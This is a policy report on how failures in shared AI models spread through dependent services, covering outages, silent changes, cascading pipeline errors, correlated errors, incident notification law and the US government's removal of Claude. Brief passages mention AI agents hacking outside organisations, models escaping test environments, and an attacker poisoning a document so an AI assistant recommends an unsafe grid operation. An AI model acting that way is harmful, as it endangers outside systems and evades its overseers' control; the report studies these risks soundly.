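An authority could begin with declarations, because they are easy to collect and name the companies involved. For the hospital's scribe, a subprocessor list might name OpenAI, and a bill of materials might add the model. The authority could then use the provider's log to confirm that the scribe company has an account and see how many requests it sends. Fingerprint tests on a sample of products would catch some entries that are wrong or out of date. If the scribe produced 90 percent fewer notes during an outage at the provider,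 the authority could also estimate the strength of the link at 0.9, a figure that dependency graphs usually lack.

The records use different identifiers. A log has an account number, a subprocessor page has a company's legal name, and an outage monitor has a web address. To join the records, the authority would need a common identifier for each product and model version, and would have to ask companies to use it in all their records.

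Even then, the links from the scribe to the coding tool and from the coding tool to the insurer would be missing. Only the organisations that receive the data could supply them. The hospital runs both the scribe and the coding tool, so it can find out that one reads what the other writes. The insurer would have to ask hospitals how they chose their codes. EU financial firms already report their technology suppliers to a register, but a list of suppliers wouldn't show the insurer's link to the coding tool, because the hospital isn't the insurer's supplier.

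### Objections to a full map

Companies will object that their choice of suppliers is a trade secret. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and the other two didn't reply. A provider's customer list would also be valuable to its competitors. These are good reasons not to publish the map, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an authority with a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators about suspicious accounts with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so providers do pass on sensitive information when they choose to.

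Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting the logs in full, because the requests may contain medical notes or private messages. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) used records from a real API service but published only totals and averages, leaving out prompts, account identifiers and figures for individual customers. That protects customers but also removes the links an authority needs. As a compromise, providers could report the business customer, the model version and the volume of requests, without any text. The authority could ask customers with large accounts what they use them for.

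The security objection is that a full map would help attackers. Li and colleagues point out that someone who knows which model a product uses can choose attacks that work on that model. Hiding the model's name offers limited protection, since their method can often identify it for a few cents. A complete map would be much more useful to an attacker, because it would show which system to attack to disrupt the most hospitals or banks, and which of those institutions have no backup. An authority could reduce this risk by publishing only totals, such as the number of hospitals that rely on a model, and keeping the links in separate, restricted databases for each sector. But separate databases would make it harder to notice that a hospital and a bank depend on the same model, so at least one team would need access to all of them.

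## How one upstream failure spreads

A map of dependence shows where a failure could spread, but not what form it would take. An upstream system can stop answering, keep answering but with worse answers, or make a mistake that the next system accepts as fact. Separate systems that are unconnected on any map can also make the same mistake on the same case because their makers built them in similar ways. A company may be ready for one of these failures and not for the others. For example, buying from a second supplier protects well against outages but much less well against mistakes that the suppliers' models share.

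### Outages

When an upstream system has an outage, every application that makes live calls to it has to manage without answers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes an 80-minute outage that began at 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026, when requests to several Claude models started to fail more often. Anthropic posted its first notice seven minutes later and reported at 01:17 that it had found the cause, which it did not name. Some of the models were back to normal by 01:35 and the rest by about 02:10. The fault affected the API, the Claude website, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so a company that relied on the API and kept the website as a backup could have had trouble with both.

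GitHub's incident reports show how a model provider's failure affects a customer, which the provider's own reports don't. GitHub is such a customer because its programming assistant, Copilot, offers models from several companies. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), trouble at an upstream provider on 16 July caused errors in Copilot for four and a half hours. The error rate averaged 1.4 percent and peaked at 30.85 percent. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026), 6 percent of requests to a different Claude model failed during a period of about an hour and a half on 23 February. Both times, users could switch to another model. GitHub now lists its model providers as a separate item on its status page so that customers can tell these failures from GitHub's own.

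The broadest count of such problems comes from Ookla, a company that measures how well online services work. It analysed 3.72 million problem reports about six AI and cloud services, which people in the United States sent to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

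The increase probably exaggerates how much less reliable the services became. Ookla calculated each service's median over all 471 days, and Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025. Its median is therefore low compared with the counts from its busier months, and a bad day in 2026 could easily exceed ten times that number. A service also gets more reports about the same fault as it gains users. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days in the data, with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025 alone, but only two high-signal days in the first quarter of 2026.

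Ookla's data have a more basic limit here, because Downdetector counts people who notice and report a problem, not dependent systems that fail. Automated systems such as fraud detectors don't file reports when a model returns an error. A nurse whose AI scribe stops working might report the scribe or call the hospital's IT department, but would have little reason to report the model behind it. The count also mixes causes, since some disruption starts in the cloud services underneath the models. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that AI is a deeper single point of failure than cloud computing alone, because customers are exposed to both the cloud's faults and the AI provider's.

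How far an outage spreads depends mainly on which systems can postpone their work. After another Claude outage on 2 June, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) wrote that customer support bots stop responding and data pipelines that use a language model to analyse text stop entirely. It described these effects in general terms, without measurements from particular companies. In the billing example, an 80-minute gap might cause only a small delay, because a hospital can code its records later in the day. A hospital that used a model to decide which emergency patients to see first could not postpone the work, and staff would have to take over at once.

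### Silent changes

In a silent change, every request still gets an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that it is worse. For example, when Jigsaw retrained Perspective, as described earlier, many texts scored lower but customers' thresholds stayed the same, so a publisher could have started letting through comments it used to block.

Luck can determine whether a faulty update causes an outage or a silent change. GitHub (2026) describes a configuration error that its staff made in Copilot during a model update on 13 January. Error rates averaged 18 percent and peaked at 100 percent, and the engineers reversed the change within 46 minutes. Recovery took another 35 minutes, until 10:46 UTC, because OpenAI was also having problems. If the faulty setting had made Copilot's suggestions slightly worse instead of blocking them, the engineers would not have seen the problem in the error rate.

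Providers' notices don't always make clear whether a model's answers have become worse. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, lists three API services as affected. In the first version, OpenAI wrote only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" could mean slow answers, failed requests or poor answers. A hospital that read the notice would have known to expect trouble, but not whether to recheck the notes the model had written that morning.

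The customer's own monitoring may not help either. Thoughtworks points out that standard tools track whether a service is running and how fast it responds, and often miss a decline in a language model's output. Somebody has to check the content, and small declines take a long time to detect. Suppose a hospital's coding tool gets 2 percent of codes wrong, and a change upstream doubles this to 4 percent. Auditors who check 50 codes a week would find an average of one error a week before the change and two afterwards, but they would also find two or more in about a quarter of the weeks before the change. After ten weeks they would have found about 20 errors instead of 10, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. By then, a hospital that issues 1,000 codes a week would have sent out about 200 extra wrong ones.

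If 20 hospitals that use the same tool pooled their audits, they would expect 40 errors instead of the usual 20 in the first week, and could raise the alarm then. But they would first have to know that they use the same tool, or different tools built on the same model. This is one reason to map shared dependencies before anything goes wrong.

### Errors passed on

Mistakes can also travel along a chain in which every system works as designed. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) chained four language-model programs to write financial reports on companies. The first copies figures from official filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns them into prose and the fourth reviews the text. Each program receives only the previous one's output. In the paper's example, Boeing's costs are given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second program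 calculates a rise in costs from this wrong figure, the third attributes the rise to supply problems, and the fourth approves the passage because it is consistent.

To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the first program's output, for example by changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent. They asked another model, GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims. It caught 72.0 percent of the errors in the first program's output but only 50.9 percent in the final text. In a separate test, 60.7 percent of the errors reached the final report when nobody checked the handoffs. That fell to 16.2 percent when a simple program compared the numbers with reference figures at every handoff. The check at the first handoff alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9 percent.

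A single check at the end left 58.4 percent of the errors in place, almost as many as no check. The experiment gave the end check no way to correct what it found, which limits what this result shows. When every handoff was checked, the next program dropped the wrong figure without inserting the right one in about a third of the cases caught, and the reports scored lower for quality than those with only an end check, 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44.

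In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested whether later steps can repair mistakes without such checks. One model proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, a second solved the question after seeing the proposal, and a third reviewed the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on three sets of questions. The published repair rates range from 1.3 to 10.0 percent, depending on the model and its position. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a guide commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude from Barrak's work that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors.

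The rates look small partly because Barrak divided by all the questions, including the many that the previous model had already answered correctly. They match the shares for one of the three sets, which came from standardised exams. The repairs were much larger as a share of the wrong answers. On the exam questions, the eight combinations produced 377 wrong first answers out of 2,104. The second models repaired 101 of these, the third models repaired 78 of the wrong answers that reached them, and the two steps together made 30 correct answers wrong. That left 228 wrong answers, about 40 percent fewer than at the start. The reduction was only 9 percent on a set of logic questions, from 478 to 436, and 23 percent across all three sets.

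Most of the repairs came when the first model was weak. When GPT-4o, the least accurate of the three in that position, answered first, wrong answers fell from 403 to 235. When Gemini, the most accurate, went first, they rose from 190 to 199. Later models can correct mistakes they would not make themselves, so they add little to a chain that starts with its best model. Reid and colleagues recommend making each agent more reliable, because every later step benefits. Judging from Barrak's counts, this may matter most at the start of the chain.

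The two experiments also differ in what the later steps can see. Barrak's models had the original question and could work out the answer again, whereas Singh and Pawar's had only the text from the previous step. Chains of separate products are usually more like Singh and Pawar's. The coding tool gets the clinical note but not the conversation, and the insurer gets the code but usually not the note. The clinician who signs the note is the last person who can compare it with what the patient said, so a careful check at that point should prevent more errors than an equally careful one at the insurer.

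Access to the evidence may not stop an error from spreading. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies a single handoff between two language models, in which the receiving model moved towards the sender's particular wrong answer although it had enough evidence to correct it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of systems made up of several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Errors typically showed five recorded steps after they entered. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90 percent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent used. Of the 95 runs, 72 ended with a wrong answer and only 23 with no answer, so the recipient would usually have had something plausible to act on.

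An error can also become more serious as it moves along a chain, when a later system turns a vague statement into a firm category. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical support chatbot for a company's employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. Another model then writes a response to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on the employee. As in the billing chain, a different organisation may run each part and see only that part.

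In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to an electricity grid. In their hypothetical case, an attacker alters a document that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation. An operator under time pressure accepts it, which puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools may reuse the same false information and slow the recovery. Neither scenario shows how often this happens, but both show why testing each component alone could find nothing wrong.

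### Errors shared by separate systems

Two systems can make the same errors even when neither feeds the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on the published answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent by chance.

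Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were linked.

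Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this. Agreement on errors is therefore weak evidence that two models share an ancestor. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to people who rely on the models. A hospital's backup scribe doesn't help if it misunderstands the same unusual drug name as the main one.

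*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tests the same idea on forecasts of future events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Correlation here is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula turns such a figure into the number of independent forecasters that would be equally useful:

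effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The formula assumes the forecasters are about equally accurate. With r = 0.77, three models are equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had an average correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. Adding more models barely helps, because with r = 0.77 the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3.

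Combining copies of a single model may not improve accuracy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between agents that run the same model, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated market, the ten agents together were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2 percent.

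Buying from different companies may not prevent shared failures. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulates financial markets with language models as traders, two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a set of models is. As models improve, each one makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be common to all of them.

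Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. A scribe company that used a second language model to watch for silent changes could therefore miss errors that both models make.

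Researchers call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 argument. Each employer, acting alone, may do best to adopt the most accurate tool for scoring applicants. But if all employers adopt it, they all misjudge the same people, and society can end up worse off than if each employer had judged independently, though less accurately. A good candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but a shared tool removes this second chance.

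Kim and colleagues tested the argument with 20 language models, real résumés and real job descriptions. In their simulation, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. If all 20 had used the same model for the same job description, they would have picked the same quarter, and 75 percent would have received none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not account for the full 20 percent.

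Insurers have a direct interest in how failures spread, because their business works best when their customers do not all suffer losses at once. On 23 November 2026 the insurance company Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), the report separates concentration risk, in which many firms depend on the same supplier, from correlation risk, in which different systems fail in similar ways. Because of these risks, using several suppliers may not make a firm's systems independent. Two products can run on the same model or cloud service, and products built on different ones can still share training data, assumptions or ways of reaching decisions. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* (2026) summarises the finding as a false sense of security.

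Correlation risk is harder to find because there may be no outage. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the pattern may appear only in insurance claims, complaints, regulators' actions or lawsuits at organisations that seem unconnected. The report is based on 50 expert interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, and doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It shows what worries people in the insurance business, but the experiments with language models are better evidence that the worry is justified.

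### One hundred services

A simple calculation shows what sharing does to risk. Suppose 100 services each fail 1 percent of the time. On average, one of them is down at any moment, whether their failures are independent or have a single shared cause. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k services are down together is

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k services out of 100. Adding up the chances for 10, 11, 12 and so on gives about 0.00000008, which is less than one in ten million. Over a year, ten or more services would be down together for between two and three seconds. If all 100 depend on one model, and it causes all their failures, they go down together 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

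The table also includes two other arrangements. In the "partly shared" case, each service still fails 1 percent of the time, but only a tenth of that failure time has a common cause. In the last row, the services are independent but use weaker models that fail 5 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Average number down | Share of time with none down | Share of time with ten or more down | Share of time with all 100 down |
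|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 1 | 37% | 0.000008% | Practically never |
| Fully shared, 1% | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Partly shared, 1% each | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Independent, 5% each | 5 | 0.6% | 2.8% | Practically never |

A shared supplier makes the sector look more reliable, because all 100 services are working at once 99 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when they fail independently. A long period without outages is therefore poor evidence that a sector is safe. In the partly shared case, the common cause accounts for only a tenth of each service's downtime, but it still takes down all 100 services for nearly nine hours a year.

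If each failure did the same damage regardless of the others, the fully shared and independent arrangements, both with a 1 percent failure rate, would do the same damage on average. But simultaneous failures do more damage when services can otherwise stand in for each other. One hospital that loses its scheduling system can send some patients to its neighbours, but 100 hospitals that lose theirs at once have nowhere to send them. For software that drafts marketing text, 100 simultaneous failures are probably little worse than 100 separate ones.

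### When a shared system is the safer choice

A shared system can be better than many weak ones. In the last row of the table, where the services use separate, weaker models, ten or more are down together 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when all 100 share one model. The average number of failures is also five times higher. A small hospital that trained its own scribe would probably get a worse one than it could rent, and its patients would not benefit from its errors being different from other hospitals' errors.

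Sharing a supplier can also help when one task needs several systems at once. Suppose a claim can go out only if the scribe, the coding tool and the billing system all work, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chain works 0.99³, or about 97 percent, of the time. If they all fail at the same time because they share a supplier, it works 99 percent of the time. The advantage disappears if the hospital meant to use one of the systems as a backup for another.

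Kim and colleagues also found benefits in a second version of their hiring simulation, where each employer could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. When all employers used a single model, the people who got jobs were hired by employers they ranked higher, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Applying to only a few employers was also less of a disadvantage. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one if employers ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model.

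Among the arrangements with language models, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did, but in that test their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. This supports using a few good models rather than many poor ones, but it doesn't support using a single model.

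Another argument for sharing a system is that one repair fixes the problem for every customer. GitHub's two incidents with Claude models ended when the upstream provider fixed the fault. If a hundred separate systems had the same fault, each would need its own repair, and some owners might never make it. A shared fault is also more likely to be noticed. If each customer has a 5 percent chance of noticing a problem in a given week, the chance that at least one of 100 customers notices is over 99 percent. This helps the other customers only if the one who notices tells the provider and the provider acts on it.

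The argument works best for outages in live calls. Once the provider restores the model, the next request succeeds, and customers have little to do beyond catching up on delayed work. The argument also assumes that the repair arrives in time, so it doesn't hold for a service that can't wait 80 minutes. The central control that makes a shared repair possible also means that one bad update can break every customer's service.

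After a silent change, the provider can restore the quality of new answers, but the old ones remain wherever customers have stored them. If the scribe's model wrote "anaemia" too readily for three months, correcting the model leaves three months of notes, codes and claims in place, and the insurer's fraud score may still reflect them. Each organisation along the chain has to find and correct its own copies. Incident response covers how customers learn that they need to do this and whether they can return to an earlier version. Correcting the model also doesn't fix a student model that has already learned from the faulty answers, or installed software that the original model wrote.

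Errors that separate models share are the hardest to repair in this way, because no single supplier controls all the models. Each maker would have to find the weakness in its own model, and might not know that its competitors' models share it. Comparing the models' errors, as Kim and colleagues did, would show the overlap. They suggest that organisations running public leaderboards track it continuously. The leaderboards already hold the answers, so this would take little extra work. Private systems such as the insurer's fraud detector do not appear on any leaderboard, so their owners would have to agree to a comparison or an authority would have to require one.

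## Responding to an incident that starts upstream

Responding to an upstream failure means noticing it, tracing it to its source, notifying the organisations it affects, containing it, restoring normal service, and repairing what the system has already produced. No single organisation has the information for all six steps, and some of the organisations involved may not know that the others exist.

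Suppose the scribe company in the billing example produces 300,000 notes a day. On 1 March the provider of its language model releases an update. From then on, one note in a thousand contains the word "anaemia" where the old version would have written "haemoglobin slightly low". After 90 days there are 27,000 such notes.

### Noticing and tracing the fault

The insurer will probably notice first, because it receives claims from many hospitals and can see one code becoming more common, but it doesn't have the notes. Each clinician sees only their own patients' notes, where a few extra mentions of anaemia look like ordinary variation. The provider handles every request but sees nothing unusual in its records.

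People notice a fault sooner when it blocks their work than when it produces a plausible note, which they may not realize is wrong. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it became aware of it.

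To trace the fault, the insurer would first ask the hospital why its codes have changed. The hospital would ask the maker of the coding tool, who could truthfully answer that the tool had not changed since February. Somebody would then have to suspect the notes and ask the scribe company, which may not have changed anything either. Only the provider knows what it changed and when, and the insurer has no contract with it.

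Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe the same problem with an invented hospital example. A company updates its speech-to-text model, which improves overall but gets worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. Another company's model reads the resulting records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its estimates become less reliable, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. The company that makes the sepsis product may never learn that the speech-to-text model exists.

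Market structure affects who can trace such a fault. If one firm owns the record system and both models, it can see the whole chain, but Hopkins and colleagues expect it to have little reason to admit a mistake. If one firm makes both models and another runs the record system, the record company can see changes in what each model writes, so it is well placed to find the fault. If every part comes from a different small firm, the hospital can easily replace the sepsis model, but this won't help if the new one reads the same faulty transcripts. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often any of this happens, but it suggests that an authority looking for a fault should ask the operator of the record system early.

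The best evidence would come from running a few hundred saved recordings through the old and new versions of the language model and comparing the notes. The scribe company could do this only if it had kept the recordings and the provider still offered the old version. A provider that retires old versions quickly therefore removes the best way to trace a fault to an update.

### Who has to be told

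Each organisation in the chain knows only its own direct customers, so a warning from the provider reaches the insurer only if the scribe company and the hospital both pass it on. Most current rules on AI incidents require organisations to report to authorities, not to the next organisation in the chain.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, must report serious incidents without undue delay. They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

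The Act's Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. These are two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. Each deadline is counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

The word "indirectly" means that a death several systems downstream could count. But the provider does not have to report the death until somebody has traced it to the provider's model, and the report does not go to the other organisations that use the model. The false anaemia notes would probably not qualify, because they mainly cause wrong bills.

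The EU also has a channel for reports in the other direction. Companies that build on general-purpose models can use it to report suspected violations by the models' providers to the Commission, according to The Brussels Times, which also reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. The scribe company could use this channel, but the insurer doesn't build on the model and would have to use the Commission's general complaints tool. Both are for breaches of the Act, and an update that makes a model worse at one task may not be one. Providers must give companies that build on their models certain documentation, which could help with tracing, but that is not a duty to warn them when something goes wrong.

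According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

The UK's rules for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, come closer to what dependents need. These suppliers must report serious incidents to regulators and to the financial firms affected, then provide updates and a final report. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists timely information sharing between suppliers and firms among the regime's aims. On 13 July 2026, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle became the first suppliers to come under the rules.

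A bank that buys a service directly from one of the four should therefore hear about a serious incident. If the bank buys a fraud-scoring tool from a software firm that runs it on the same cloud, the software firm is the cloud company's customer, and the bank may have to rely on that firm to pass on the news. The FCA also says the regulators concentrate on services that matter to the whole system, not on everything a supplier sells, so the rules do not automatically cover a model that one of the four offers.

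California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as a developer losing control of a model, and neither requires the developer to warn its customers. Even if all the rules in this section applied to the provider of the scribe's model, the hospital and the insurer would probably not be told about an incident.

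### Containing the fault

Once the provider knows about the fault, it has to decide whether to switch off a model that gets one note in a thousand wrong. Switching it off would stop the false diagnoses, but every clinician who uses the scribe would lose it. If the model stays on, clinicians can keep working, but 300 more faulty notes will go into medical records every day.

A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Shutting down does less harm than continuing if

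e × H > D

where e is the share of outputs that are faulty, H is the average harm from a faulty output, and D is the average harm when an output does not arrive. Suppose a false "anaemia" adds $500 to a bill, and writing a note by hand takes $20 of a clinician's time. Continuing then costs 0.001 × $500 = $0.50 per note, against $20 for a shutdown, so the model should stay on while the provider looks for a fix. Now suppose another hospital uses the same model to check drug doses, also with one error in a thousand. A wrong check does $100,000 of harm on average, and a pharmacist can do the check by hand for $20. Continuing costs $100 per check, so this hospital should stop using the model at once.

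The same fault therefore calls for opposite decisions at two customers. The provider can measure e once it knows what to look for, but it rarely knows H or D. Even its customers have only part of this information, because the insurer pays for a wrong code. D also depends on how many organisations lose the service at the same time and for how long. A hospital can manage a day of handwritten notes more easily than a month.

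The provider has other options besides leaving the model on or switching it off.

| Option | What happens to new faulty outputs | What it costs dependents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | They stop at once | Every live call fails, including those that would have returned good answers | A backup or a manual process at each customer |
| Rollback to an earlier version | They stop once the old version is running | Little, except for customers that have already adapted to the new version | An old version that still exists and does not have the fault |
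| Restricted access | They stop for the uses or customers the provider blocks | An outage for those customers only | Knowledge of what each customer uses the model for |
| Warning only | They continue until customers act | No outage, but each customer has to check its own outputs | Customers who receive the warning and can act on it |

For the anaemia fault, rollback is clearly the best choice if the old version is available. It would be a poor choice if the update had closed a security hole, because rollback would reopen it. Rollback can also cause new problems. For example, if a customer has built its search on embeddings from the new version, queries embedded with the old version may not match them.

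Restricted access would suit the hospital that checks drug doses, but the provider may not know which account is the hospital's, especially if requests come through a gateway shared by many customers. A warning leaves the decision with the people who know the consequences, so the provider has good reason to send one whatever else it does. However, a warning reaches only direct customers, and software that receives the model's outputs can't act on an email. The provider could add a field to each API response that marks the model version as faulty, so that programs could stop or ask for human review. This would also help indirect dependents if each system passed the mark on with its own output.

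All the options except the warning assume that the provider controls the computers the model runs on. The provider doesn't control them when customers have downloaded an open-weight model or run a private copy. In the Anthropic case, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California accepted the company's unrebutted evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after supplying it for the Pentagon's systems. Such copies don't change by themselves, which gives their users some protection from silent changes, but those users have to contain any fault themselves.

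### Restoring service

Customers have to test whether a corrected model works for them before they restore service, even if the provider has explained the fix, because only they know what their own systems need. This testing can take time. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operational use, cloud companies and the department, without Anthropic's supervision, run security tests and evaluate the model's answers to prompts that imitate real work.

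Customers also have to undo any workarounds. Suppose the hospital noticed the extra anaemia codes in April and set its coding tool to ignore the word "anaemia" unless the note also recorded a blood transfusion. This rule also drops real cases of anaemia that needed no transfusion, which the hospital may accept while the fault lasts. Once the provider corrects the model in June, the rule drops only real cases. The hospital needs to know the date of the repair as much as the date of the fault, and so does an insurer that adjusted its fraud detector.

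### Repairing what the system already produced

A rollback changes which model handles new requests, but it does not correct the 27,000 notes, the codes and claims made from them, or any student model or installed software that came from the faulty version. If the insurer retrained its fraud detector on claims from March to May, it trained the detector on the mistakes too.

To correct the affected records, the provider and its customers would need something like a recall of a faulty car part. Each note would need a label with the model version and date, and the label would have to stay attached when the hospital turned the note into a code and sent it to the insurer. Claims aren't currently required to carry this information, so the insurer couldn't identify the affected ones even if it had the provider's full list of versions and dates.

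Someone would then have to separate the faulty outputs from the good ones. The scribe company produced 27 million notes in the 90 days. If one percent of them correctly mention anaemia, a search for the word would return 270,000 correct notes and 27,000 wrong ones. At two minutes each, checking all 297,000 would take 9,900 hours. Running the old version on the recordings and comparing the results would narrow the search, but GAO found that some scribes may not keep recordings.

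Other kinds of output need different fixes. Embeddings are fairly easy to replace if the owner has the original texts. A student model needs further training or replacement, and its developer needs a record of which training data came from the faulty version. Installed code is easier to recall in that publishers already number their releases and can send out updates, but it is hard to tell which code the model wrote.

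Even if a recall is possible, somebody has to pay for it. Hopkins and colleagues divide the possible responses into recourse, which stops the harm, repair, which returns the injured party to its earlier state, reparation, which compensates it, and prevention. They argue that a response happens only if it is achievable and the parties either agree to it or have no choice. In the billing example, recourse is possible without anyone else's cooperation, because the hospital can simply stop using the scribe. Repair requires the scribe company, the hospital and the insurer to work together. For reparation, the insurer would probably ask the hospital for its money back, and the hospital would then seek the money from the scribe company. Hopkins and colleagues warn that model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility, in which case the costs would stay with the companies downstream.

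### Removing Claude from US government systems

Finding and removing a provider's models is the hardest part of a recall. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies and military contractors to do this with Anthropic's models, although the models had no new fault. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March.

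Civilian agencies cut off direct access quickly. According to the district court's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the first day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It was therefore still working out what relied on the model after the decision to switch it off.

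Trump gave departments that used Claude more heavily, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic later argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it. The two positions are compatible if stopping immediately would have done more harm than a few more months of use, but that argument is stronger for a small risk than for an urgent one.

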